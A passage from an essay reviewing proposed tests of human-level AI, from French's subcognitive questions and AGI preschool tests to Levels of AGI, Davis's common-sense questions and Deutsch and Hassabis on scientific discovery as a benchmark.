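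Ratings would work too. The interrogator asks for a rating, from 0 to 10, of "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear or of a glamorous film star. French expected most people to find it sweet for the bear, because it recalls "snugly" and "cuddly", and hopeless for the film star. The interrogator could also ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places. Many people remember hiding in them, though no definition of dry leaves mentions it.

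French didn't think the organisers could ban these questions, because a test of intelligence has to include questions about categories and analogies, and those depend on the same associations. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience bicycles, crowded corridors and long trousers so differently that a good interrogator could identify it, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything to do with intelligence.

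In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) tried to answer French's questions using only statistics from text. He used the search engine AltaVista, which then indexed about 350 million English pages, to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near words such as "bear" or "actress". He converted the proportions to a scale from 1 to 10 and got 10 for the teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film, and 1 for the actress, which is the order French had predicted.

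The result is clever but fragile. Turney's scale gave the highest proportion a 10 and the lowest a 1, so only the order and the middle rating were real findings. Guessing would put three items in the right order one time in six. The actress's proportion rested on a single page, and two more such pages would have put her above the accountant. Turney also used his own judgement to turn the questions into searches, though he allowed himself only one attempt at each. Still, he showed that text contains some of the associations that French thought only experience could provide, and today's language models learn from far more text than AltaVista indexed.

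Turney nevertheless agreed that the Turing test is too strong, because a truly alien intellect would fail it. French (2000) repeated that even the standard version is too hard and too human-centred to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the rating games are as reliable as French supposed. It gives the example of "Flugly", which at least one author considers a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like "fugly", a word from student days. The encyclopedia also considers the charge of chauvinism irrelevant, because Turing never claimed that a machine that fails his test is unintelligent. This defends Turing, but not anyone who treats failure on a technical test as proof that a machine falls short of human level.

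French's subcognitive questions have little bearing on technical knowledge. Understanding why a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum doesn't require having hidden in a pile of leaves, and the being with eyes on its knees could learn the proof as well as anyone. An alien physicist might therefore pass a technical test but fail Turing's.

The parable applies better with one change. To resemble the technical test, the philosophers' test for flight would have to be something like flying over the Himalayas, which some geese can do. Passing it wouldn't require behaving like a seagull, and anything that passed could certainly fly. But the island's seagulls, the only things the philosophers were sure could fly, would fail this test, although they would pass French's seagull test.

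French also complained that Turing's test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although a dog is more intelligent than a sparrow and an eight-year-old child is more intelligent than a dog. A technical exam can award partial marks, but most adults would score close to zero, as would the child and the dog, so the marks would barely distinguish them.

### Intelligent people who would fail

In *What does the Turing test really mean?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen and the autism researcher Michelle Dawson argue that many intelligent adults would fail the imitation test, including some who do well on IQ tests. An autistic person, for example, may not share the social assumptions behind a question, so the judges may find the answer "off". Cowen and Dawson also mention a woman whom a judge took for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

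Cowen and Dawson suspect that Turing might have failed the test too. His school called him "ludicrously behind" and expected him to be a problem for any community. A BBC producer complained about his hesitant speech. He was also gay in a country that persecuted him for it, so he knew what it was like to fail to pass as someone else. They therefore read his paper partly as a warning against dismissing minds that we can't easily categorise, and they summarise much of it as "Inability to imitate does not rule out intelligence".

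Cowen and Dawson admit that the evidence about Turing himself is thin. Nobody tested him, and nobody can be sure whether he was autistic. They also cite a commentator who thought the transcript of a discussion between Turing and other scientists read like computer-generated conversation, but that criticism applies to the other scientists as much as to Turing.

In 1995 the researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that many people would fail the imitation game, and even that half of humanity would, since the judge must call one of the two players a machine. The Stanford encyclopedia replies that losing can't show that a person lacks intelligence, even though a machine can demonstrate intelligence by winning. This is fair for Turing's game, in which the human is only there for comparison. But in a graded technical exam the humans also receive marks, and a low mark does show that a person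 can't answer the questions.

A technical exam would fail different people than a conversational test does. The autistic mathematician who puzzles Turing's judges might do very well, at least on mathematics, because a proof isn't graded on whether it sounds natural. A sociable nurse whom every judge would recognise as human would score almost nothing. Cowen and Dawson's examples show that a test can miss intelligence that is obvious in other settings, as a technical exam would miss the nurse's, but not that a technical exam is unfair to unusual minds. For some of the people in their examples, it would be the fairer test.

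### Whether people could learn the theory

A defender of the technical test can reply that the nurse doesn't know quantum field theory but could have learned it. On this view, human-level intelligence includes the ability to learn such theories, and a machine that can't explain them may lack that ability.

This reply changes what the test is supposed to measure from knowledge to the ability to learn, a change many researchers would welcome. Pennachin and Goertzel hold that only a system capable of learning can be intelligent, and French ended by recommending that people discuss intelligence in terms of learning, categorising and making analogies. But an exam on existing theories measures learning ability only indirectly, because the result also depends on teaching. A machine may fail because it can't learn or because nobody has taught it, and very good teaching by its developers may explain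 a pass.

Park (2020) makes a similar distinction about language in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. A child raised in a jungle without other people won't learn to speak because the environment is missing, while an animal cub raised by people like a baby won't learn because it lacks the capability. The nurse's ignorance of field theory is probably closer to the child's case.

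Park thinks that most existing tests of human-level AI are too difficult, including Turing's and the "robot college student" test, in which a machine must enrol at a university and pass its courses. Park argues that a good test should require only the minimum that counts as human-level, and suggests starting with an agent that has no language and seeing whether it can acquire some in a suitable environment, without explicit rewards for each word. Park's team was building a simulated nursery for this test, with toys and a caregiver, meant to cover development up to twelve months. Park considers learning from other people's experience the important skill. For example, someone who has never tried cola can learn to like the look of it either by drinking some or by hearing that the dark, sparkling drink tastes good.

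This bar may be too low, because a system might learn fifty words and then stop. Park argues by induction that an agent able to acquire one new description without relying on earlier language can go on to acquire any other, but the argument doesn't rule out such a system.

Nobody knows how many people could learn quantum field theory, which weakens the reply that people could learn it. Those who do have usually got through years of courses and selection, so we can't infer much about everyone else from their success. If a good share of adults couldn't learn it even with patient teaching, then a test of the ability to learn it also requires more than ordinary human intelligence.

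If we credit people with what they could learn, we should also ask how efficiently machines learn. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that children learn from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. In a comment at Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objected that the difference in data is too large to dismiss this way, and that a child must be recognising patterns, whereas a model relies on the volume of data.

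The chess comparison is a good answer if the question is how well someone plays now. By that standard, though, the nurse knows no field theory. If the nurse gets credit for being able to learn it in a few years from a few dozen books, then the comparison also has to include how much material a machine needs.

Turing suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. Before that education, the machine would fail every test of knowledge, however well it could learn.

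Examiners who want to measure learning could invent a small theory, give a machine and a group of adults the same written lessons on it for a day, and then question them all. People who had studied mathematics would probably still learn it faster, so prior education would affect the marks.

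## The case that lesser general systems could impress without passing

At first, Turing's child machine couldn't keep up an adult conversation for five minutes, and it wouldn't know what a quantum field was. But suppose it could learn the names of new toys, work out which of two boxes holds a ball, and apply what it had learned about stacking blocks to cups. If a single program had learned all this in 2010, without anyone rewriting it between tasks, it would have been a scientific landmark.

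The famous programs of that period were far more skilful and far narrower. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but would have needed substantial reprogramming to tackle any other kind of problem. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but fumbled a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. Adams and colleagues thought all such systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old.

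People who make this case can accept that passing a conversation test is sufficient but not necessary for human-level intelligence. Their complaint is closer to French's, that such a test ignores degrees of intelligence, since a pocket calculator and a machine with the mind of a four-year-old would both fail.

### Tests for a machine with a child's abilities

Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, wrote that it isn't so hard to recognize a human-level AGI, but that judging progress toward one is much subtler. He suggested two kinds of test. In Online School Tests, a machine would try to succeed in existing online education. AGI Preschool (AIP) Tests were for early systems that control a robot or a virtual body in a world like ours. They drew on the theory of multiple intelligences, which holds that people have several distinct kinds of intelligence, such as linguistic, musical and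 spatial. Goertzel added that a system taught purely through text might need quite different tests.

Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, described how to set up such a preschool in an online virtual world. Adams and colleagues later sketched the furniture, including a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, and chests of balls to kick or throw. They also gave sample tasks, which show what modest general ability might look like:

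- Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the machine must say where Sam thinks the ball is. A program that only keeps track of the ball will answer "the blue box" and be wrong.
- The machine learns to build a pyramid of blocks from demonstrations and rewards, and then learns with spoken instructions as well. It succeeds if the instructions speed up its learning, so a clumsy pyramid doesn't matter.
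- A robot answers simple questions about moments when it received an unusually large or small reward. It should remember those moments better than random ones.

*Paper Summary*, a review of the preschool proposal, agrees that Turing's test requires too much adult knowledge of an early system, but finds the preschool too hard as well. The preschool's suggested tasks include reviewing music and counselling another person, which many adults do badly. The reviewer would start with abilities that children develop before age two, because the preschool's tasks assume that a system can already communicate, and learning a language is the main difficulty. Park's simulated nursery follows much the same idea.

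*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the preschool. In a virtual home, an AI system attempts eight tasks suited to five- and six-year-olds, such as organising a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving puzzles, and the researchers use the results to estimate its "cognitive age". They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, extra modules for seeing and acting, and ran each task 10 to 15 times. On simple tasks, such as understanding what a button does, the models approached 30 points out of 100, which the researchers treat as baseline competence. The models struggled with puzzles and with cleaning a room, but did better at choosing gifts, which depends mostly on language.

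These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The added modules may also have caused some of the failures. Still, the models could write fluently about physics while struggling with a child's puzzle, so a test based on the order in which children gain abilities may not suit a machine that didn't develop like a child.

### Tricky cognitive synergy

By 2011 Goertzel suspected that partial progress might be hard to measure in principle. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) consider several tests that a system might pass before it reached human level, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, answering questions about a story, completing an elementary school's reading curriculum, or learning an arbitrary video game. For each test, some researchers thought it captured the core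 of the AGI problem, while others expected a narrow program to pass it. The only way to find out was for many people to work hard on the test for a long time.

Goertzel and Wigmore start their explanation with cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, these included several memory systems, each with its own way of learning. For simplicity, Goertzel and Wigmore imagine ten components. A system with all ten reaches human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

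They give no formula, but a simple count produces the same pattern. Suppose each task needs five of the ten components, and every combination of five is equally common. There are 252 such combinations. A system with eight components can do only the tasks whose five components are all among those eight, which make up 56 of the 252.

| Components in place | Combinations covered | Share of tasks it can do |
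|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.3% |
| 8 | 56 | 22% |
| 9 | 126 | 50% |
| 10 | 252 | 100% |

Adding the last of the ten components doubles what the system can do, but halfway through the work its builders have almost nothing to show. This depends on how many components each task needs. If each task needed only one, a system with five components could do half of all tasks, and progress would be easy to see.

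Synergy explains why an unfinished system would be weak. Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger assumption, called *tricky* cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, someone could build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six. They find this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others must be more flexible than one that works alone, which makes it more complicated and harder to build. They had noticed this in their work on OpenCog.

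If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a narrow program will beat a partly built AGI on any test that either could attempt. A car without a gearbox will lose a race to a bicycle, but the loss doesn't show how close the car is to completion. Since two-thirds of an AGI may be about as useful as two-thirds of a human brain, they conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling results before the system is complete.

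At face value, this counts against the view that lesser systems could impress, because a partly built AGI of this kind would fail the adult conversation and probably impress no one. The case for recognising lesser systems is much stronger for machines with complete but childlike minds than for half-built adult ones. A four-year-old arguably has all ten components in a weak form, and so can attempt almost anything, though badly. In 2011 it was an open question whether AI research would produce childlike machines or only ones with missing components.

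The argument also gives developers a convenient excuse for poor results, because under this hypothesis no test can distinguish a team that is two-thirds of the way to AGI from one that is getting nowhere. Goertzel and Wigmore recognised that it might look like an excuse. They insisted that they would love to have a rigorous way to test their own progress, not least to persuade sceptics and funders, and admitted that they had proved nothing.

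Tom Michael, a commenter on the post, described a similar problem in assessing people with brain injuries. Planning depends on many mental processes, so a patient's poor planning doesn't show which process the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would help isolate the damage, but as Michael pointed out, those are likely to be the easiest tasks for a narrow program.

### The 2012 roadmap

The article by Adams and colleagues grew out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Its twelve authors, including Goertzel, took their final goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. To plan a path to that goal, they mapped human development on two axes.

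One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages. Infants learn to perceive, move and search for hidden objects. From about two, children form mental images and use language, but they can't yet coordinate their ideas logically. From about six they can reason about classes and numbers, and from adolescence about hypothetical events. The other axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the social side of development. It runs from turning speech into silent thought, through learning with a teacher's help, to using a culture's tools, such as books and calculators.

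The authors placed seven scenarios on this map:

- **Video games:** The machine learns unfamiliar games from the picture and sound, with the score as its reward. Even *Pong* might be too hard to begin with.
- **Preschool:** A robot or virtual agent does the kinds of activity described above.
- **Reading:** The machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum, from picture books to judging whether an author is being fair.
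- **Stories and scenes:** It turns a story into a sequence of film, or describes a film in words.
- **School:** An avatar joins a real high-school class, and examiners assess how it learns and gets on with the other students as well as its answers.
- **Coffee:** A robot knocks on a stranger's door, finds the kitchen, and makes coffee to the householder's taste. This test comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and most ten-year-olds could pass it with a little practice.
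- **Employment:** This is Nilsson's goal, at the far corner of the map.

Adams and colleagues used a sequence of childhood stages but refused to fix an order in which machines should acquire abilities. Robotics projects usually began with perception and movement, while logic-based projects began with language and inference, so any official order would have favoured one side.

They offered a rough scale based on 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, emotion and social interaction. A system that did well on tasks covering 25 per cent of the areas (about four), in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. At 50 per cent (seven), its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent (about thirteen) they could say they were almost there. A machine could therefore earn recognition without being able to discuss any academic subject.

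Goertzel put his name to both this scale and the argument that partial progress may be impossible to measure. The two are compatible, because the scale measures what a system can do, while the synergy argument is about how many of its components are finished. But if synergy is as strong as the ten-component example suggests, most systems would score close to zero for years and then rise quickly, spending little time near the middle of the scale. Adams and colleagues also warned, following earlier work by Laird and Wray, that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest.

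### The robot college student

Goertzel also proposed a test for full human-level AGI, the robot college student test, which Park considers too difficult. The machine must earn a degree in the same classes and under the same rules as human students. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still held that such tests, including Turing's, may be fairly straightforward, while measures of partial progress remain controversial.

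The degree course has an advantage over a two-hour interview because the machine has to learn new subjects over several years. It would also give intermediate results, since a machine might finish the first year but not the degree.

Partial versions of the test vary widely in difficulty. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began a project to build an AI that could win a place at the University of Tokyo by March 2022. According to UCLA Faculty Association's *From Inside Higher Ed* (2016), the researchers abandoned that goal after finding that the system would have trouble processing certain exam questions. A prototype took a standardised admissions test that year but didn't score high enough for the university to consider it.

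A year later, a robot did complete a college course. Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reports that Bina48 took a 16-week class on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California, alongside 31 classmates, and finished with a grade of "superior quality". The teacher, William Barry, had helped the robot's developers prepare it, and said the aim was for it to communicate and build rapport with the students. The grade is very weak evidence that the robot learned any philosophy. The Japanese project failed a much harder test but probably taught researchers more.

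Language models also complicate the test. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that they can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. They have a graduate's knowledge, but passing an exam doesn't show that they could learn a new course as a student does, which is what enrolling them was meant to test.

### What researchers expected in 2009

Any ranking of lesser systems depends on which abilities are harder to build, and specialists disagreed about that. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies. The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones:

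- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight years old
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond human intelligence

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for AI passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent, and 2075 for 90 per cent. When respondents asked which version of the test to consider, the surveyors steered them towards an hour-long conversation, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one through trickery.

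Almost everyone expected superhuman intelligence to come last or at the same time as the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. One respondent expected Nobel-quality science before success in the Turing test, because a machine in Turing's test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought both required the same kinds of intelligence, but that passing the Turing test also meant faking human irrationality and emotion. A third thought the third-grade milestone might come first through advances in language processing alone, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

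These answers cast doubt on whether such systems are "lesser". If the first two respondents were right, a machine could win a Nobel Prize and still fail the imitation test, though it should do very well in a technical one. The third respondent's worry applies to every milestone based on childhood abilities, because a machine may pass a test written for eight-year-olds without having their other abilities. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the same survey, also reports strong disagreement about the timing and order of the milestones.

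The sample was tiny, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive. The median dates are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed. These flaws matter less for the disagreement over order, which is striking among people who shared so many assumptions.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme for giving credit for partial generality. They compared it with the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss a car that drives itself on some roads without arguing about whether it is truly self-driving. The scheme separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well).

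| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

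Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed the models as Emerging AGI, and thought the next level, Competent AGI, best matched many older definitions of AGI.

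ChatGPT could thus get credit for its breadth while falling well short of a skilled adult. Morris and colleagues thought it was clear that "broad but imperfect generality is impactful", since people also perform unevenly. These models were already useful even though they were clearly unfinished, which also counts against the more pessimistic reading of the synergy argument.

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so the standard is stricter than it looks. To be Competent at quantum field theory, a machine would have to match the median person who has learned it. But a Competent AGI has to reach the Competent level only on *most* tasks, so it could know no physics and fail that part of a technical interview.

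If the list of tasks includes a lot of specialist work, most people would fall short of the Competent level, as well as the older standard of doing most human professions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with "roughly median human-level intelligence", which ignores the difference between skilled adults and people in general. It adds that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

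Morris and colleagues don't explain whether an "unskilled human" could be four years old, so it is unclear where a childlike machine belongs at the bottom of their scale. If the term means an untrained adult, the preschool robot that Goertzel hoped for falls below Emerging AGI.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme by Morris and colleagues classifies systems only as narrow or general. A machine that handles a fifth of human tasks well fits neither category. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, one of which requires a system to operate across the majority of human cognitive domains.

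*A Definition of AGI* goes further and scores each system from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. A system with full marks on eight abilities and none on the other two would score 80 per cent. In Goertzel and Wigmore's example, a system with eight of ten components is badly impaired. Abilities and components are different things, but the total score still gives full credit for one ability when another is missing. If one of the missing abilities were long-term memory, a score of 80 per cent could be very misleading.

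*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) describes a general problem underlying these disagreements. We can sometimes rank two things without a unit for measuring them, and we can't rank some pairs at all. A machine that beats another at every task ranks higher, but if one tidies rooms and the other proves theorems, their order depends on how much each task counts.

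### Impressiveness and gaming

A critic can object that whether a system is impressive depends on the audience as well as the machine. LessWrong Wiki's *AGI Sputnik moment* records that Goertzel coined that phrase in 2011 for a demonstration that would convince the public that AGI is feasible, as the Soviet satellite did for space travel. He hoped such a moment would bring money to OpenCog. But a charming robot may impress the public more than a machine that learns slowly and generalises well.

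Generous labels can also do harm. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng complains that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the claim by setting a much lower bar than the ability to do any intellectual task a human can. He thinks this misleads people, including high-school students who avoid certain subjects because they think AGI will make those subjects pointless. A label like "Emerging AGI" invites this confusion, since an advertiser can easily drop the first word. But a machine's generality can still deserve recognition under a more carefully chosen name.

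The best way to answer the charge of subjectivity is to specify in advance what the machine must do and what help it may have. For example, other people can check a claim that a machine learned three unfamiliar games from the screen and the score, and that nobody changed its code between them, whether or not they find the result exciting.

Developers could still game the test by building a system that passes without the ability behind it. Adams and colleagues worried about what they called the "big switch statement", a collection of separate narrow programs with a simple mechanism that picks the right one for each task. They replied that many of their tasks require learning and generalisation, so even the separate programs would have to learn a good deal. They also preferred broad families of tasks in unfamiliar settings, such as a preschool the developers haven't seen.

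Commenters on Goertzel and Wigmore's post proposed other remedies. Russell Wallace suggested a compound test of many different tasks, because success on one shows nothing about the others. Goertzel answered that weighting the tasks differently would rank different systems first. Richard Loosemore wanted to see a system's history, so that a coffee-making robot would count only if it had learned its way up to making coffee. Goertzel thought developers could fake this too, by programming in the finished skill and having the machine reveal it gradually. An inspector who could read the code and watch the machine learn something new would probably catch this, but a judge who saw only the performances might not.

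More recent proposals try to keep the tasks secret or new. Burnell and colleagues want to use questions that developers haven't seen, and in March 2026 they announced $200,000 in prizes from Google DeepMind for new tests of learning, attention, social cognition and two other abilities that existing tests cover poorly. Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. They note that it is easy to show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level, by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, but that showing it is one takes much longer. They don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but say it will probably be very high and below 100 per cent.

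*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the levels make it harder to move the goalposts, because the question no longer has a single yes-or-no answer. It also notes that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, so people can still move the goalposts gradually.

In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Goertzel recommends treating standard tests as "useful tools to play with" and doubts that any of them can measure general intelligence as a thermometer measures temperature. He was discussing *The Tong Test*, which proposes evaluating machines in everyday situations, such as finding a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill beside a spilled cup of coffee. A machine that picked up the baby first would show some common sense, even if it could not discuss quantum field theory.

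## The case that explaining known theories is not enough

A machine could also fail in the opposite way, by discussing quantum field theory fluently and then picking up the hundred-dollar bill. Critics with such machines in mind think a technical interview is too easy, or at least easy where it should be hard. Some say it leaves out questions that seem too obvious to ask. Others object that explaining a theory is much easier than discovering one, or that answering questions isn't the same as doing a job.

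### What everyone knows

Examiners write science tests for people, so they ask about what students find difficult. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) that this makes the tests poor measures of a machine. He first made the argument in 2014. Exams leave out what "any fool knows". This doesn't matter when people take them, because they all know it already, but a program may not, and learning more formal science won't necessarily teach it. Davis finds it easy to imagine a program that manipulates the equations of general relativity and quantum electrodynamics but doesn't know how ordinary things behave.

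Davis's two papers on the subject contain dozens of sample questions, including these:

- A watermelon is a foot long and a sandwich bag is four inches wide. Will the watermelon fit in the bag? Could you make it fit by folding it?
- A jar with a tight lid stands on a table, with a few peanuts inside. Joe shakes the jar and puts it back. Where are the peanuts? In a second version, the peanuts start on the table outside the jar.
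- A cow dies. How long will it be until the cow is alive again?
- On the day of Ed's birth, his mother was in Los Angeles and his father was in Boston. In which city was Ed born?
- George pours a little bleach into his milk by accident. Can he drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow any bleach?

The two peanut questions share nearly all their words, so a program that only matches words will probably give the same answer to both.

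Davis also went through a sample of the SAT physics test, which American students took when applying to college. Only eight of its 75 questions drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. A question might mention a car, for example, but any other object would have done. New York State's science test for nine-year-olds drew on far more everyday knowledge, but it had other faults. One question listed the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asked pupils to predict the next. The expected answer was 54. Davis pointed out that it is much easier to write a program that continues the series than one that detects that the question is nonsense.

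These criticisms apply less to an open-ended interview. Davis wanted essay answers and questions about variations on a physical situation, and a good interviewer uses both. An expert could ask about the watermelon between two questions on field theory, though most probably wouldn't think of it, for the same reason that the examiners didn't. But in Anthony's exam on Metaculus, the interviewers have to favour the humans, so they would have a motive to look for such questions.

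The examples are also out of date. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, Davis (2015) proposed whole tests made of them and expected that at most a few of the questions would be easy for programs. Language models now answer questions like these without much trouble, although Davis's own may have been in their training data. The underlying argument still holds, because nobody can list everything that people find too obvious to mention. According to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was still complaining in February 2026 about elementary mistakes by systems that excel at competition mathematics.

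Davis also worried that the public would misread exam results. After a program took a verbal IQ test for young children, newspapers reported that it was as clever as a four-year-old. But the program couldn't chat, make up a story or follow directions, all of which four-year-olds can do. A headline about a machine with the mind of a physics graduate could mislead people in the same way.

### Domains of stupidity

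Davis insisted that the questions must be easy for people. Otherwise, testers risk what he called the "superhuman human" fallacy, setting a standard that nothing could meet. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, came closer to setting such a standard in the forum post *General intelligence test*.

Armstrong started from the "no free lunch" theorems, which he took to show that no algorithm can do well in every environment. For any algorithm, someone can design an environment where it does badly. People therefore tend to define a general intelligence as one that does well in most environments. Armstrong instead defined it as one that doesn't behave stupidly in a novel environment. A judge applying this definition cares more about the machine's worst performance than its best.

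He thought Turing's test had the same purpose, since a machine can't prepare a reply for every possible conversation. But he suspected that a machine might get through most conversations with text from the internet and clever algorithms. So he thought the judge should choose from the much larger range of real-world problems, keep the choice secret, and be free to change the rules or cheat.

Suppose a machine behaves stupidly in 2 per cent of all domains. A judge who tries 20 domains at random has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of finding at least one of them, and a judge who tries 100 has an 87 per cent chance. A judge who knows where such machines usually go wrong will need fewer attempts. But a person could fail the same test. If a person behaves stupidly in 20 per cent of domains, a judge who tries 20 at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

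One reader of the post asked why Armstrong had set a bar that individual humans generally can't reach. Another pointed out that people fail at novel tasks as mundane as finding a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong agreed that humans are stupid in a lot of domains, and thought that groups with computers and enough time are much more generally intelligent than individuals. He also conceded that his criteria were unfair to the machine and not yet well defined.

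A fairer version would count only mistakes that nearly every adult would avoid, so nobody would fail for missing a typo. The judge would ask Davis's kind of question, with Armstrong's freedom to choose the subject. This could supplement a technical interview, but a pass would mean only that the judge hadn't found a gap yet.

### Solving quantum gravity

A machine without such gaps might still only repackage what it had read. David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, has admitted he once thought a program would have to be an AGI to hold an open-ended conversation. Language models can now hold one, and he doesn't consider them AGIs.

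On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman's example was quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. Physicists have sought one for about a century. Altman asked whether it would be enough if "GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity and could tell you its story", including the problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that one, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

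Deutsch gives the story behind a solution as much weight as the solution. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, whereas a program turns a prompt into an output. In his view, science begins when someone sees a problem, guesses at explanations and criticises them. A machine that solved quantum gravity because a user had typed "solve quantum gravity" would therefore supply only half the evidence for general intelligence, because it would not have chosen the problem.

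However, language models are good at writing stories. One could write a touching account of its long obsession with black holes even if it had never been obsessed with them. To check the account, someone would have to look at the records of the work, including the machine's instructions and discarded guesses.

It would also be hard to confirm the solution. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, but the effects that would distinguish them are too small for current experiments to detect. Even if GPT-8 produced an elegant and consistent theory, physicists might not know whether it "really did solve it". Windows Central adds that a machine could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of subjects.

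If human-level intelligence required passing Altman's test, no human who has ever lived would qualify. Altman himself told the newspaper *Die Welt* that same week that scientific discoveries humans can't make on their own would start to feel like "superintelligence", Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody knows whether humans could solve quantum gravity on their own, but a century of failed attempts suggests that it is well above ordinary human ability.

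Deutsch can answer that he accepted a solution as sufficient evidence of AGI and never called it necessary. His other examples of creativity are much more ordinary. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he describes a gardener who has no fixed idea of what a garden is and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it. He calls mental arithmetic, by contrast, mindless. By his standards, a test of general intelligence could involve gardening instead of physics, though it would be harder to mark.

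The interview also contains a point in favour of testing known theories. Deutsch says a student has to guess what a teacher means, using the teacher's words only as clues, because knowledge can't be transferred directly. If that is right, anyone who understands field theory has partly reinvented it, and explaining is closer to discovering than the complaint assumes. The interviewer in such a test then has to find out whether the candidate understands the theory or only remembers the words. Deutsch doesn't credit language models with this kind of understanding. He finds them very useful, and thinks he writes about twice as fast with them, but believes that AGI lies in "almost the opposite" direction.

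### A machine that knows nothing after 1911

Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system could rediscover a known theory. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he described the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive something like general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, Hassabis said, "that would be AGI."

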